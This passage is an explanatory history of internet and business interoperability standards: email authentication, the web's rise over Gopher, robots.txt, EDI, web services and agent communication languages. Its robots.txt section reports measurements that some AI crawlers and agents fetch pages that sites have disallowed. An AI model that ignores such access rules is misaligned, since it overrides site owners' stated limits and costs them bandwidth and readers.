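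Some early defences against spam made email less open. Spammers had been sending mail through other people's servers to hide where it came from, so many operators stopped relaying mail for strangers, a practice the early networks had depended on. Servers also began to discard suspicious messages without telling the sender. Klensin accepts this in practice but calls it "extremely dangerous", because people rely on email either arriving or being returned.

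Identifying the sender took longer. Three additions to email now handle most of this identification. All three use DNS, where a domain's owner can publish information that any mail server can read.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), introduced in 2003, lets a domain's owner list the machines that may send its mail. When a message arrives with bank.example on the envelope, the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on the bank's list. This works because the machine's numeric address is the one part of the sender's identity that is hard to fake. But SPF checks only the envelope, which Ben never sees, and it can fail when someone forwards a message through a machine that isn't on the list.

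With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending organisation's server signs the text and some of the headers with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key in DNS. The signature stays valid after forwarding as long as nobody changes the signed parts, so a mailing list that adds a footer can break it. A valid signature proves that some domain signed the message, but that domain may not be the one in the From line.

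Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), first published in 2015, closes this gap. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. By default, a subdomain such as mail.bank.example matches bank.example. The domain's owner also publishes a request that receivers do nothing about failing messages, treat them as suspicious, or reject them. Receivers can send the owner reports, which often reveal legitimate mail that the owner forgot to set up for authentication.

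Suppose the bank has set up all three correctly. A criminal could try the following:

| The criminal's method | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use bank.example on the envelope and in the From line | Fails | No valid signature | Fails |
| Use and sign with the criminal's own domain, but put bank.example in the From line | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Register bank-support.example and use it everywhere | Passes | Passes | Passes |

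The last row shows a limit that Herr and Levine (2026) acknowledge in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. DMARC does not deal with lookalike domains, or with a false display name beside a genuine address. A pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the message, and that owner may be a spammer.

The checks also broke some honest uses Klensin wanted to protect. When Ada posts to a mailing list and the list adds a footer, the copy sent to other members can fail DMARC. If north.example has asked receivers to reject failures, those members may never see her message, and the list may unsubscribe them because their addresses seem dead. Herr and Levine therefore advise domains with ordinary users not to request rejection, and forbid receivers to reject mail solely because a domain requests it. They also expect most organisations to ignore the advice.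 Mailing lists have adapted by putting their own address in the From line, and none of the more elegant solutions has become widely used.

### Who adopted the checks, and why

Adoption took decades. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) found SPF records for 60.2% of the top million domains in 2023, compared with about 37% in a 2014 study. SPF was less common among domains in general. A 2020 scan of about 168 million domains found it on only 25%. DKIM is harder to count because its keys are stored under names that outsiders cannot list without first seeing a signed message.

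A published SPF record may also do little to prevent forgery. Czybik and colleagues found that 34.7% of domains in their data allowed more than 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail, and showed that such loose lists make it easier to forge mail that passes SPF. They also told 111,951 operators about errors in their records, and the operators fixed 3.3% of the faulty entries within two weeks.

These figures make sense given who benefits. A small business that publishes an SPF record mostly protects other people from messages that misuse its name, and its own inbox is no cleaner until others do the same. A few organisations have offered rewards for adoption. *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* describes the incentives that SIDN, the registry for Dutch domain names, gives to registrars that set up the checks for their customers.

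The large mailbox providers made the checks much harder to avoid. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Smaller senders need at least SPF or DKIM. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed for its consumer mail services in May 2025. Bulk senders must publish a DMARC policy, but they can comply without asking receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails the check.

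These companies acted before the IETF formally approved DMARC. The 2015 version was only an informational document, and the IETF published DMARC as a Proposed Standard in May 2026, nearly 44 years after SMTP. The designers of agent protocols must also choose whether to verify identity from the start.

### Who runs the servers now

Google could set such rules because so many recipients use its servers. Among the popular domains that UC San Diego's *Who's got your mail?* tracked from 2017 to 2021, Google handled the mail for 28.5% and Microsoft for 10.8%. Less popular domains often use other large companies, such as GoDaddy, a domain name seller and web host that served 29% of a .com sample made up mostly of such domains. The share of organisations running their own mail servers shrank over the same period, and more than a quarter of those that stopped moved to Google or Microsoft.

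A more recent measurement had similar results. In September 2026, Park and colleagues found that 33.1% of the domains in their sample could receive mail encrypted to resist future quantum computers. Google's servers accounted for about 87% of those domains, or about 29% of the whole sample.

The same result shows an advantage of concentration. When Google upgraded its servers, more than a quarter of the sampled domains gained the new encryption without doing anything. Domains that relied on Microsoft had to wait. Park and colleagues found no support at any Microsoft mail server they tested, including those that serve nist.gov, the domain of the US agency that standardised the new method. They also found that email still favours delivery over security. When their test server accepted only the new encryption but still allowed unencrypted mail, four of the six large senders that could not use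 the new encryption sent their messages unencrypted.

Concentration also brings risks that a federated system should in theory avoid. An outage at one provider can cut off mail for thousands of organisations, and a single breach can expose them all. Liu and colleagues add that choosing a provider means choosing the law that governs it. Google is an American company, so US authorities can use a warrant to obtain mail it holds, even if the mail belongs to someone who has never lived in the US.

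Small operators mostly have trouble getting their mail accepted. SMTP still lets them send to anyone, but the receiving server doesn't have to put the message in the inbox. Large providers judge the sending server partly by its past behaviour, and a new server has none. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) suggests that large providers may add to concentration by quietly blocking some IP addresses in the name of fighting spam. This is plausible and fits Nottingham's point about the work of running a mail server, but nobody in this literature has measured how many small operators gave up because of such blocking. Some may have preferred to pay someone else to do the work.

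Email filtering has become a separate business. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that 13% of the top 1,000 domains routed their incoming mail through one of two filtering services.

Email users still have one freedom that users of most messaging apps lack. An organisation with its own domain can leave Google by changing its MX record and keep its addresses. Someone whose address ends in gmail.com cannot take it to another provider, because Google owns the domain.

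## Why did the web overtake its rivals?

The web's main rival, Gopher, was simple, cheap to run and already popular, unlike the late and expensive standard that SMTP beat. Programmers at the University of Minnesota released Gopher in 1991, and in early 1993 it was the usual way to browse information on the internet. By the spring of 1994 the web carried more traffic, and a few years later hardly anyone used Gopher.

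### Menus and pages

A Gopher user saw a numbered menu and chose an item, which opened either another menu or a document. To fetch a menu, the user's program sent its name to a server, which replied with one line per item. With spaces in place of the tabs that separate the parts, a line might read:

`0Opening hours   /library/hours   gopher.north.example   70`

The 0 marks a text file (a 1 would mark another menu). The title that the user sees comes next, followed by the file's location, the machine that holds it and the port number, which identifies the Gopher service on that machine. The machine could be anywhere, so a menu in Minnesota could list a file in Australia.

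Tim Berners-Lee designed the web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Its pages are written in HTML, a language that marks up text with tags, and programs fetch them with HTTP. Authors put links inside the text. For example, `<a href="http://south.example/jackets">our jackets</a>` appears as the words "our jackets", and clicking them fetches another page. *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* argues that Gopher and the web were both forms of hypertext, but Gopher relied on administrators to maintain menus, while the web left the links to authors. Web readers could also find something to read after every click, whereas Gopher's menus contained only titles.

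Publishing on Gopher was easier than on the web. An administrator could put existing text files in a folder and let the server list them, but web authors had to learn HTML. Levine (2016), in an online discussion of *The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol*, recalled that a Gopher server was "vastly easier" to set up. The Gopher chapter of his 1993 internet guide was twice as long as the web chapter because there was more on Gopher to describe.

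The early web didn't look likely to succeed, either. In 1992, Berners-Lee proposed a combined system to Gopher's makers, according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016). Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, looked at the web, saw that it had no graphics and declined.

### When the web passed Gopher

*Web Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) gives a count of websites and both systems' shares of traffic on NSFNET, which was then the internet's main American backbone.

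| Month | Gopher's share of traffic | Web's share of traffic | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 130 |
| December 1993 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 623 |
| June 1994 | 3.7% | 6.1% | 2,738 |
| December 1994 | 3.6% | 16.0% | 10,022 |
| March 1995 | 2.5% | 23.9% | not given |

The monthly chart in Sanders (1994), *WWW packet count info and history*, shows web traffic overtaking Gopher traffic in April 1994. Lee reports 6,958 known Gopher servers that month, more than twice the number of websites Gray counted in June. The web therefore attracted more traffic with fewer publishers. Lee warns that traffic figures exaggerate the web's lead, since a page with pictures requires several files and a Gopher document only one.

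Growth rates for 1993 are even less reliable. Lee cites 997% for Gopher and 341,634% for the web, but the web began that year with about 0.002% of the traffic. *How popular is the Web?* measured a 187-fold increase between January and December.

### How much did the licence fees matter?

Gopher's popularity brought its makers more work but little money. According to MinnPost, the team never had more than six core members, who also answered the university's computer help line. In early 1993 the university announced that it wanted payment for commercial use of Gopher.

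In *gopher licensing*, a public online discussion, Johnson (1993) asked whether the University of Minnesota was claiming the Gopher protocol or only its own software. McCahill replied that it was only the software. Anyone could write an independent Gopher program and do as they liked with it, and universities could keep using Minnesota's version for free.

The price of the Gopher server is less clear. Franks (1993), in *FYI*, complained that scholarly journals could not afford 7.5% of their gross receipts plus $5,000 a year. MinnPost describes fees of hundreds or thousands of dollars, depending on the business. Two days after Franks's complaint, Lewis (1993), in *FREE gopher server perl script*, published a replacement server that he had written in a morning and that was free for any use, including resale.

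It was therefore easy to avoid the fee, at least for a basic server, but users were still uncertain about the licence terms. In Johnson's discussion, one of Gopher's programmers admitted that lawyers had not really looked at them. An engineer at NASA asked whether an agency that was neither commercial nor educational would need a licence, and said that restrictive terms would force his group to abandon Gopher. Others who had contributed corrections to the code wondered whether they would have to pay to use their own work.

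The dispute also threatened Gopher+, an extended version that Minnesota was still developing. Franks expected programmers to write free servers that would not support it. Lewis's server didn't support it, and he thought the extensions turned "an elegantly simple protocol into a horror".

CERN did the opposite. According to its *Licensing the Web*, it gave up its rights to a basic browser, a basic server and a library of shared code on 30 April 1993. Companies could then build these into products without asking permission or paying. However, Thaler and Aboba note that the browser source code was at first open only for academic use.

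Levine thinks the licence harmed Gopher as much as any technical weakness did, and Lee quotes Berners-Lee as saying that rumours of a licence "provoked a general re-evaluation". But the traffic figures don't show users suddenly leaving Gopher. Its share of traffic more than doubled in the year to June 1994. In July 1993, four months after the dispute, Wiggins (1993), in *PS chart*, still reported Gopher's "dominance and growth" over the web.

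Ordinary readers had little reason to leave Gopher over a fee they didn't pay. Programmers and companies had more reason, but their choices would have taken longer to affect traffic. CERN's release and the Mosaic browser also came within months of the fees, so the traffic figures can't show how much each of the three mattered. The licence probably does more to explain why Gopher failed to catch up than why the web pulled ahead. Gopher's six developers, who also had to answer a help line, could not match the web's developers alone, and the dispute discouraged people who might have helped.

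### Why Mosaic attracted readers and publishers

Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina released Mosaic in early 1993 at NCSA, a supercomputing centre in Illinois. It was free to download and showed pictures within the text instead of in a separate window. Carpenter (2016), who had worked at CERN, recalled that the web did not take over until Mosaic, after which "it was no contest". Pictures also became more practical as modems got faster. Lee adds that Gopher programs soon gained many of Mosaic's features, so a better interface is only part of the explanation.

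A web server was useful from its first day because it needed no other servers. One of the web's first uses at CERN was to look up colleagues in the telephone directory, which worked even if no other organisation used the web. This is the stand-alone benefit that makes adoption worthwhile for the first firm in the ten-firm example. Unlike Gopher, the web also did not require publishers to register with anyone, which Thaler and Aboba credit with helping it grow.

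Mosaic solved the same problem for readers by opening Gopher menus and FTP file archives as well as web pages. Suppose there were 1,000 Gopher servers and 100 websites. A Gopher program could reach 1,000 of them and Mosaic could reach all 1,100, so a reader lost nothing by switching. Unlike the gateway in the ten-firm example, Mosaic worked in only one direction. It gave web users access to Gopher, but most Gopher programs could not display web pages, so readers still had a reason to switch.

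Publishers at first had the opposite incentive. If 30 of every 100 readers used Mosaic, a Gopher server could reach all 100 and a website only 30. This may be why Gopher servers still outnumbered websites in the spring of 1994. Levine remembers a server that avoided the choice by generating web pages from Gopher menus. Without such a server, a publisher needed a reason to give up the other 70 readers, such as pictures, links within the text or forms. Thaler and Aboba single out forms, which let a reader type in an order and send it back, because they made commercial uses possible. As more readers installed browsers, publishers lost fewer readers by choosing the web.

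### Features that old software can ignore

Inline pictures depended on a new HTML tag. Andreessen proposed `<img>` on a mailing list on 25 February 1993, the day Johnson asked about Gopher's licence. Berners-Lee and others suggested more general designs, but Mosaic's developers went ahead with `<img>`. A page could then contain:

`This jacket comes in blue. <img src="jacket.gif"> Sizes run small.`

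Browsers skip tags they don't recognise and continue with the text. A browser from 1992 didn't support `<img>`, so its users missed the pictures on a page but could still read the text. Publishers could therefore add pictures immediately without losing readers who had old software.

This rule works less well when a new tag surrounds text. After Netscape introduced `<script>` in 1995 to embed small programs in pages, older browsers skipped the tags but displayed the code as text. Authors had to put the code inside an HTML comment, which old browsers skipped, while new ones could still run the code.

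HTTP has a similar rule for headers, the named lines that accompany each request and reply. Suppose a browser can unpack compressed files:

1. The browser adds the line `Accept-Encoding: gzip` to its request.
2. A server that recognises the line may compress the page and add `Content-Encoding: gzip` to its reply. The browser then unpacks the page.
3. A server that doesn't recognise the line ignores it and sends the page uncompressed.

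An HTTP client or server can upgrade before the other without breaking anything, because the receiver ignores what it can't use. Email's `EHLO` greeting achieves something similar, but the server has to list its features first.

Ignoring a header is safe only when the header is optional. If a customer's program sent a hypothetical `Max-Price: 50` header, an older server would ignore it and might charge $80. A client that adds a new condition needs a way to make the server refuse requests it doesn't fully understand.

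Gopher was extensible too, though less so. It originally gave each item a one-character type, which limited the kinds of file it could describe. Gopher+ used longer descriptions, and McCahill expected the new version to work with older programs. Lee thinks the original protocol's limits were "only a small part of the story" and that the shortage of people developing Gopher mattered more.

### Incompatible browsers

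Because browsers skipped unknown tags, any browser maker could invent one without consulting the others. Netscape added `<blink>` for flashing text and Microsoft added `<marquee>` for scrolling text. These tags were irritating but harmless. Developers had more trouble when both companies offered the same function, such as letting a script change a loaded page, in different ways. They wrote two versions of their code or put up notices recommending one browser.

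Some servers also began to choose which page to send by reading the `User-Agent` header, which gives the browser's name. Netscape's browser used the name Mozilla, so Microsoft put "Mozilla" in its own browser's header to receive the same pages. Most browsers still include the word.

Faulty pages caused further differences between browsers. In `<b>blue <i>jacket</b></i>`, the author has closed the bold and italic tags in the wrong order, and each browser maker had to decide how to repair this. They repaired such pages instead of taking the simpler option of refusing to display them, because a reader who saw an error in one browser and a normal page in another would probably blame the first browser. W3C nevertheless introduced XHTML, a version of HTML that required browsers to stop at certain errors. Few sites used it in this strict form, partly because Microsoft's browser did not support it.

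In 2004, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to continue developing HTML outside W3C. They studied how existing browsers handled faulty pages and wrote a step-by-step procedure that all browsers could follow. W3C later adopted much of this work, and since 2019 it has left the main HTML specification to WHATWG. A new feature normally needs the support of at least two browser makers, and the editors can remove features that browsers don't implement.

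The specification therefore came to follow what browsers did, which made it more accurate and made browsers more alike. This also gave a few companies great influence over the standard, since a feature that Google, Apple and Mozilla all refuse to build is unlikely to become part of it.

### robots.txt and the crawlers that ignore it

The web also has a rule that depends entirely on good manners. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, for example to build a search index. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a software engineer in Britain, proposed that each website keep a file called robots.txt listing what crawlers should leave alone. The operators of early crawlers discussed the idea on a mailing list and agreed on a short text, which warned that nobody enforced it. A shop's file might read:

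```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

A crawler that follows the rule fetches this file first and looks for its own name. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should stay away from the whole site. The asterisk covers all other crawlers, which may visit everything except the checkout. The file can't stop a crawler that doesn't read it or uses a false name.

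The convention was nearly three decades old when the IETF published it as a Proposed Standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022. RFC 9309, which Koster wrote with three co-authors, states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, so a site that wants to keep a page private still needs a password.

Search companies had good reasons to obey websites' crawling rules, since their crawlers needed continued access. Site owners tolerated the crawlers because search results sent them readers. AI products weaken this exchange. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew study of 900 American adults, who clicked an ordinary Google result in 15% of visits without an AI summary and 8% of visits with one. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference. Crawling also costs websites money. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites a Wikimedia Foundation report that AI bots accounted for about 35% of the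 foundation's page views but over 65% of its most resource-intensive requests.

Website owners responded by adding rules. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had instructions for GPTBot by July 2025. Some of these instructions allow the crawler, so the figure is not the share of sites that block it.

Measurements of compliance disagree, partly because researchers counted different things:

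- *Controlled tests.* Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded bot traffic to 36 websites they controlled, and on one busy site posted three increasingly strict files for two weeks each. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* summarises their result: bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.
- *Large AI companies.* *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research in which the major AI crawlers generally obeyed. It also cites a finding that some apparent violations came from other bots using a false name.
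- *Page requests.* TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for content, found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 went against explicit rules, as Digiday reported.
- *Page-fetching agents in Europe.* For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of identified agents reached forbidden addresses, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). This count excludes the crawlers that collect training data.

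One of TollBit's two figures is a share of page requests and the other is a share of agents, so they do not show that compliance improved. The company also profits when publishers worry about unauthorised use, although that alone does not make its numbers wrong.

Some of the disagreement is about what the rule covers. RFC 9309 deals with automatic crawlers. When a user asks an assistant to read one page, its maker can argue that the assistant is more like a browser, and browsers have never checked robots.txt. According to Google's documentation, fetches started by a user generally ignore the file. A publisher may see no difference, since in both cases a machine takes the text and the reader may never visit the site.

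Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, has proposed a more precise request. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes the company's `Content-Signal` line, which states separately whether a site accepts search indexing, use in AI answers and AI training. Older crawlers can skip the line, as old browsers skip new tags, so publishers can add it without breaking anything. Compliance remains voluntary, so owners who want to keep a bot out have to block it at the server, as some companies now do with shopping agents.

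## What happened when companies' computers first had to trade with each other?

Companies began sending each other orders by computer in the 1960s through electronic data interchange (EDI), in which one company's system sends a structured document, such as an order or an invoice, straight to another's. Large manufacturers and retailers still depend on it. In the 1990s researchers designed languages in which software agents could negotiate, and around 2000 the big software companies tried to let programs find and use services from businesses they had never dealt with. Neither plan worked out as intended, but both were closer than email or the web to what AI agents now need to do.

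### What an electronic order contains

X12 is the usual EDI format in North America, and EDIFACT, a United Nations standard, is common in Europe. In X12's *Tax Exempt Purchase Order*, a sample message, an aerospace company orders 25 parts from a supplier. The message has 15 lines, called segments, including these five:

```
BEG*00*SA*XX-1234**20170301**NA~
N1*BY*ABC AEROSPACE*9*1234567890101~
PO1*1*25*EA*36*PE*MG*XYZ-1234~
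SCH*25*EA***106*20170615~
AMT*TT*900~
```

A tilde ends each segment. Asterisks separate the items within it, and an item's position determines what it means:

- `BEG` gives the order number, XX-1234, and the date, 1 March 2017.
- `N1` gives the buyer's name and its number in a business directory.
- `PO1` is the first item ordered: 25 units at $36 each. The code `MG` means that XYZ-1234 is the manufacturer's part number.
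- `SCH` requires all 25 units to arrive by 15 June.
- `AMT` gives the total, $900.

The other segments include the buyer's address and tax exemption, and an instruction not to substitute another product. The last segment gives the total number of segments, so the supplier's software can tell if any are missing.

In EDIFACT, the item ordered might look like this:

```
LIN+1++XYZ-1234:MF'
QTY+21:25'
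PRI+AAA:36'
```

The content is the same, but the separators, codes and order of items differ. A supplier with customers on both sides of the Atlantic may therefore need software for both formats.

### Why each pair of companies needed its own setup

A supplier that receives its first X12 order still has to learn how that buyer uses X12. *What makes EDI so hard?*, published by the EDI software company Stedi, gives the product number as an example. X12 fixes where the number goes in the order but allows 544 kinds of identifier, because some companies use their own stock codes while others use barcode numbers or manufacturers' part numbers. The supplier has to find out which kind each buyer uses and match it to its own records, which developers call mapping. Walmart might also attach a gift message to a whole order while Amazon attaches one to each item, so a brand that sells through both has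 to handle both.

Large buyers issue guides to how they use the X12 standard. 3M's *Purchase Order* (2024), for example, uses version 4010, which dates from the late 1990s. Newer versions exist, but if a buyer switches, its suppliers may have to change their mappings too.

EDI therefore saves less work than the earlier count of connections suggests. If 10 retailers and 1,000 suppliers adopt X12, they need 1,010 implementations instead of 10,000 custom connections, but each retailer-supplier pair still needs a mapping. If a mapping takes a fifth of the work of a custom connection, the 10,000 mappings add as much work as 2,000 connections, raising the total from 1,010 to 3,010.

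Damsgaard and Truex (2000), in *Binary trading relations and the limits of EDI standards*, argue that companies renegotiate the meaning of an electronic data interchange (EDI) standard in each trading relationship, and that better drafting could not remove this work. They conclude that a standard can provide a basic grammar but never an "Esperanto" for business. Their evidence is a handful of cases, but the company-specific guides suggest the same.

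Trading partners also needed a contract about the messages themselves, since they could not be sure how a court would treat an agreement between two computers. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation relating to the legal aspects of electronic data interchange* (1994) offered a model contract, partly to save small companies from drafting their own. Its main terms were:

- *Validity.* Neither company may challenge a contract solely because they made it by EDI. The contract begins when the acceptance reaches the computer of the company that made the offer.
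- *Evidence.* Courts may use the companies' message records as evidence, and both must keep them for at least three years.
- *Lost messages.* If the sender requests an acknowledgement, the receiver has one business day to send it, and must not act on the message until it has. If none arrives, the sender can notify the receiver and treat the message as void.
- *Security.* The companies must be able to check who sent each message and whether anyone has altered it.
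- *Liability.* Neither company pays for the other's indirect losses, but each is responsible for any intermediary it hires.

The rule on lost messages covers the dropped connection in the jacket example, but a customer would not want to wait a day to find out whether she had bought a second jacket. The model contract also left each pair of companies to write a technical annex covering codes, time limits and tests. The annex and the mapping add little to the cost of each order for a factory that orders parts every week, but they would cost somebody buying one jacket more than the jacket itself.

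### How large buyers made suppliers adopt EDI

The Berkman Center's *Interoperability Case Study* describes how General Motors, Ford and Chrysler combined EDI with just-in-time manufacturing, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them. Retailers such as Wal-Mart and Sears soon followed. Their systems recorded each sale immediately, and suppliers used the data to decide what to restock.

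Small suppliers often had little choice about adopting electronic data interchange (EDI). Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter, in *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations* (1995), report that carmakers and department stores had threatened to drop suppliers that did not adopt it. They also interviewed managers at seven small suppliers to the government of British Columbia, which was planning to buy through EDI. Two of the suppliers already used it. Of the other five, the three that relied heavily on government sales were willing to adopt it, and the two that relied on them less were reluctant.

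Seven companies are too few to establish a general pattern, and five of them were describing plans. But *Empirical Test of an EDI Adoption Model*, a survey of senior purchasing managers, also found that outside pressure predicted a company's intention to adopt EDI, as did its readiness and the benefits it expected.

Companies that adopt EDI under pressure may gain little. Iacovou and colleagues cite a cost of a few hundred dollars for basic EDI software, but more than $10,000 to connect it to a company's other systems. One of the seven suppliers was a one-person engineering business with about $15,000 in working capital. The five companies without EDI all expected to run it on a separate personal computer, print the orders and process them by hand, which the researchers considered no better than using a fax machine. An office furniture retailer did much better because its main supplier handled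 installation, maintenance and training. Its software turned salespeople's office layouts directly into orders, so the retailer needed fewer clerks and made fewer mistakes.

The buyers' gains could be large. In *Business Value of Information Technology*, Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur (1995) used a decade of data from Chrysler's assembly plants to estimate that better exchange of information with suppliers saved the company about $60 per vehicle. Savings on preparing and sending documents brought the total to over $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year. These figures do not include its suppliers' gains or losses.

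A 1995 model by Wang and Seidmann, *Electronic Data Interchange*, suggests how EDI could hurt suppliers. The buyer pays more to suppliers that adopt EDI and orders more from them, at the expense of the others. Only the buyer and the final customers may gain, as with the shops that accept agents only to win back sales from one another. The model also implies that a buyer may do better by subsidising suppliers than by forcing them to adopt EDI, or by leaving out those for whom adoption costs too much. But case studies of German and British carmakers in *The role of EDI in inter-organizational coordination in the European automotive industry* suggest that EDI helped both the carmakers and their suppliers to streamline their work.

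Even the carmakers' influence had limits. *Determinants of EDI Adoption and Integration* cites studies in which adoption of electronic data interchange (EDI) was not high among American car suppliers, especially those that sold to other suppliers rather than to the carmakers. EDI is still uncommon among companies. In 2024, 5.6% of EU enterprises sold through EDI-type messages, compared with 20.7% through websites or apps, according to Cross-Border Magazine's *Marketplace Usage Across the EU*. Yet EDI-type sales brought in more revenue than web sales in 2022, according to Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics*. EDI carries large, regular orders between companies that know each other, and most small businesses take electronic orders in other ways.

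### The plan for a public directory of services

In the late 1990s, XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with a tag, seemed to offer a better way to exchange business data. Where X12 has `25*EA*36`, an XML order might have `<quantity>25</quantity><unitPrice>36</unitPrice>`, which a developer can read without looking up positions and codes. But the `<unitPrice>` tag doesn't specify whether the price includes tax. According to Computable's *standards too many and too late* (2001), XML was in use everywhere by then, but each industry consortium was writing its own set of tags. The Berkman Center reports that few companies adopted XML versions of EDI, and that many that did used them in ways that were not fully interoperable.

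Software companies meanwhile used XML to build a general system for programs to call one another, known as web services. It had three main parts. The first, SOAP, was a format for messages. Leaving out some technical declarations, a SOAP request for the price of a jacket might be:

```
<Envelope>
  <Body>
    <GetPrice>
      <item>jacket-17</item>
      <size>M</size>
    </GetPrice>
  </Body>
</Envelope>
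```

The shop's reply would use the same kind of envelope, with a price or an error inside. The envelope can also have a header for extra information.

A file written in the Web Services Description Language (WSDL) listed a service's operations (such as `GetPrice`), the data each one took and returned, and the address to call. Programming tools could read the file and write much of the connecting code.

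The remaining part was a directory called Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI). Kim and Rosu (2003), in *A Survey of Public Web Services*, describe how the parts would work together:

1. A company builds a service and describes it in a WSDL file.
2. The company lists the service in a UDDI registry.
3. A customer's program searches the registry and fetches the WSDL file.
4. The program calls the service using SOAP.

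Microsoft, IBM and the software company Ariba founded the UDDI project in 2000, and a free public registry opened in May 2001. An analyst quoted in Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort* said the original vision was for a company to publish how it wanted to do business, so that others could find this information and use it to start a relationship.

Kim and Rosu checked the registry every week from August to November 2003. About 1,000 of its entries referred to web services, but some 67% of those did not lead to a WSDL file. On the last day, 294 services had valid files, and only 4% of these used encrypted connections, which a company would want before sending a real order. The site with the most services was a collection of programming examples. The number of working services shrank slightly over the three months, with a noticeable drop when a server hosting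 54 services from a Microsoft programming competition went offline.

IBM, Microsoft and SAP, which had joined as an operator, closed the registry on 12 January 2006. Their announcement, OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, said the registry's main purpose had been to test the specifications, a goal it had "met and far exceeded" with over 50,000 entries. The operators' separate implementations did share data successfully, but Kim and Rosu's findings give little sign that companies used the registry to find new trading partners. In Thaler and Aboba's terms, the registry was deployed but lacked an application that used it.

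Microsoft's blog post *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005) attributes the registry's poor data to a lack of funding. Anyone could add an entry, but nobody checked the entries or removed dead ones. Companies kept using UDDI for internal directories, where an IT department could maintain the entries.

Better maintenance would not have solved the whole problem. If a manufacturer's program had found unfamiliar companies that sold steel bolts, their WSDL files would have shown it how to request a price, but not whether the companies were honest, whether the price included delivery, or who would pay if the bolts broke. A purchasing manager could have asked for references and negotiated a contract. The analyst in Computerwoche's report similarly said that there is "always a human element" in starting a business relationship.

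People could find web services through search engines, without a central directory. *Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web* (Al-Masri and Mahmoud, 2008) collected 5,077 distinct addresses of WSDL files, which describe web services. Most of the addresses came from search engines, and 63% of the available services were active. Companies had put the files on their own websites, where search engines found them, much as agents can now look for a discovery file on a company's site.

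### Why simpler web APIs spread instead

An application programming interface (API) is a way for one program to use another. Many companies skipped SOAP and let programs use ordinary HTTP requests. To ask for the price of a jacket, a program might request the address `https://shop.example/items/jacket-17?size=M` and receive:

`{"price": 80, "currency": "USD"}`

The reply is in JSON, a compact text format that most programming languages can read easily. A developer could try such a request in a browser, without the special tools that SOAP often required. Amazon offered its product data through both SOAP and plain HTTP with XML replies, and in 2003 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly reported that 85% of the usage was through plain HTTP.

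Companies could also publish an API without agreeing on anything with their competitors. Like an early website, an API was useful as soon as one outsider wanted to use it. The result was that every company designed its own. A second shop might give the price of the same jacket as:

`{"amount": 8000}`

If one shop's API lists an $80 price in cents, as 8000, a program written for a shop that uses dollars could read it as $8,000. Developers avoid such mistakes by reading each company's documentation and writing separate code for each API. OpenAPI, a widely used format for describing an API's operations and data in a form that software can read, makes this easier. Like WSDL, it describes each API but doesn't make different APIs alike.

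These differences are tolerable when a program needs only a few services. A shop, for example, might connect to one payment company, one delivery company and one email service. Companies that need many connections can pay a specialist such as Zapier, which maintains links to thousands of applications. A personal agent that might visit any of 1,000 shops is in a much worse position. Some regulators have pushed banks towards common APIs, but most industries have no equivalent.

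### Languages for software agents

Researchers had already designed more ambitious standards for communication between agents. One of these, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), came out of a US research programme in the early 1990s. Each KQML message began with a verb such as `ask-one`, `tell` or `advertise`, which showed the message's purpose. The content followed, in whatever notation the agents shared. Agents called facilitators connected agents with others that could help them, a job similar to the UDDI registry's.

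The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards group founded in 1996, developed a successor called the FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). It had 22 types of message, including `request`, `agree`, `refuse`, `propose` and `inform`. With it, Ada's agent might ask a shop's agent to change an order as follows:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name ada-agent)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name shop-agent))
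  :content "((action (agent-identifier :name shop-agent)
             (change-size order-1234 M)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology clothing-orders
  :reply-with r1)
```

The `language` line specifies the notation of the content, and `reply-with` gives a label that the shop's agent repeats in its answer. The shop's agent can reply with `agree` and later send `inform` to confirm the change, or reply with `refuse` and a reason. If it cannot interpret the message, it replies with `not-understood`.

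Most of the difficulty lies in the `ontology` line. An ontology is an agreed set of terms and definitions. This one would have to specify whether `change-size` amends the order or cancels it and places a new one. FIPA standardised the outer message, but the clothing industry would still have had to write `clothing-orders` and persuade shops to follow it, the same work that industry consortia faced with XML.

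FIPA also tried to define what its verbs meant in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent *i* could properly send `inform` to an agent *j* about a statement φ only if:

`B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)`

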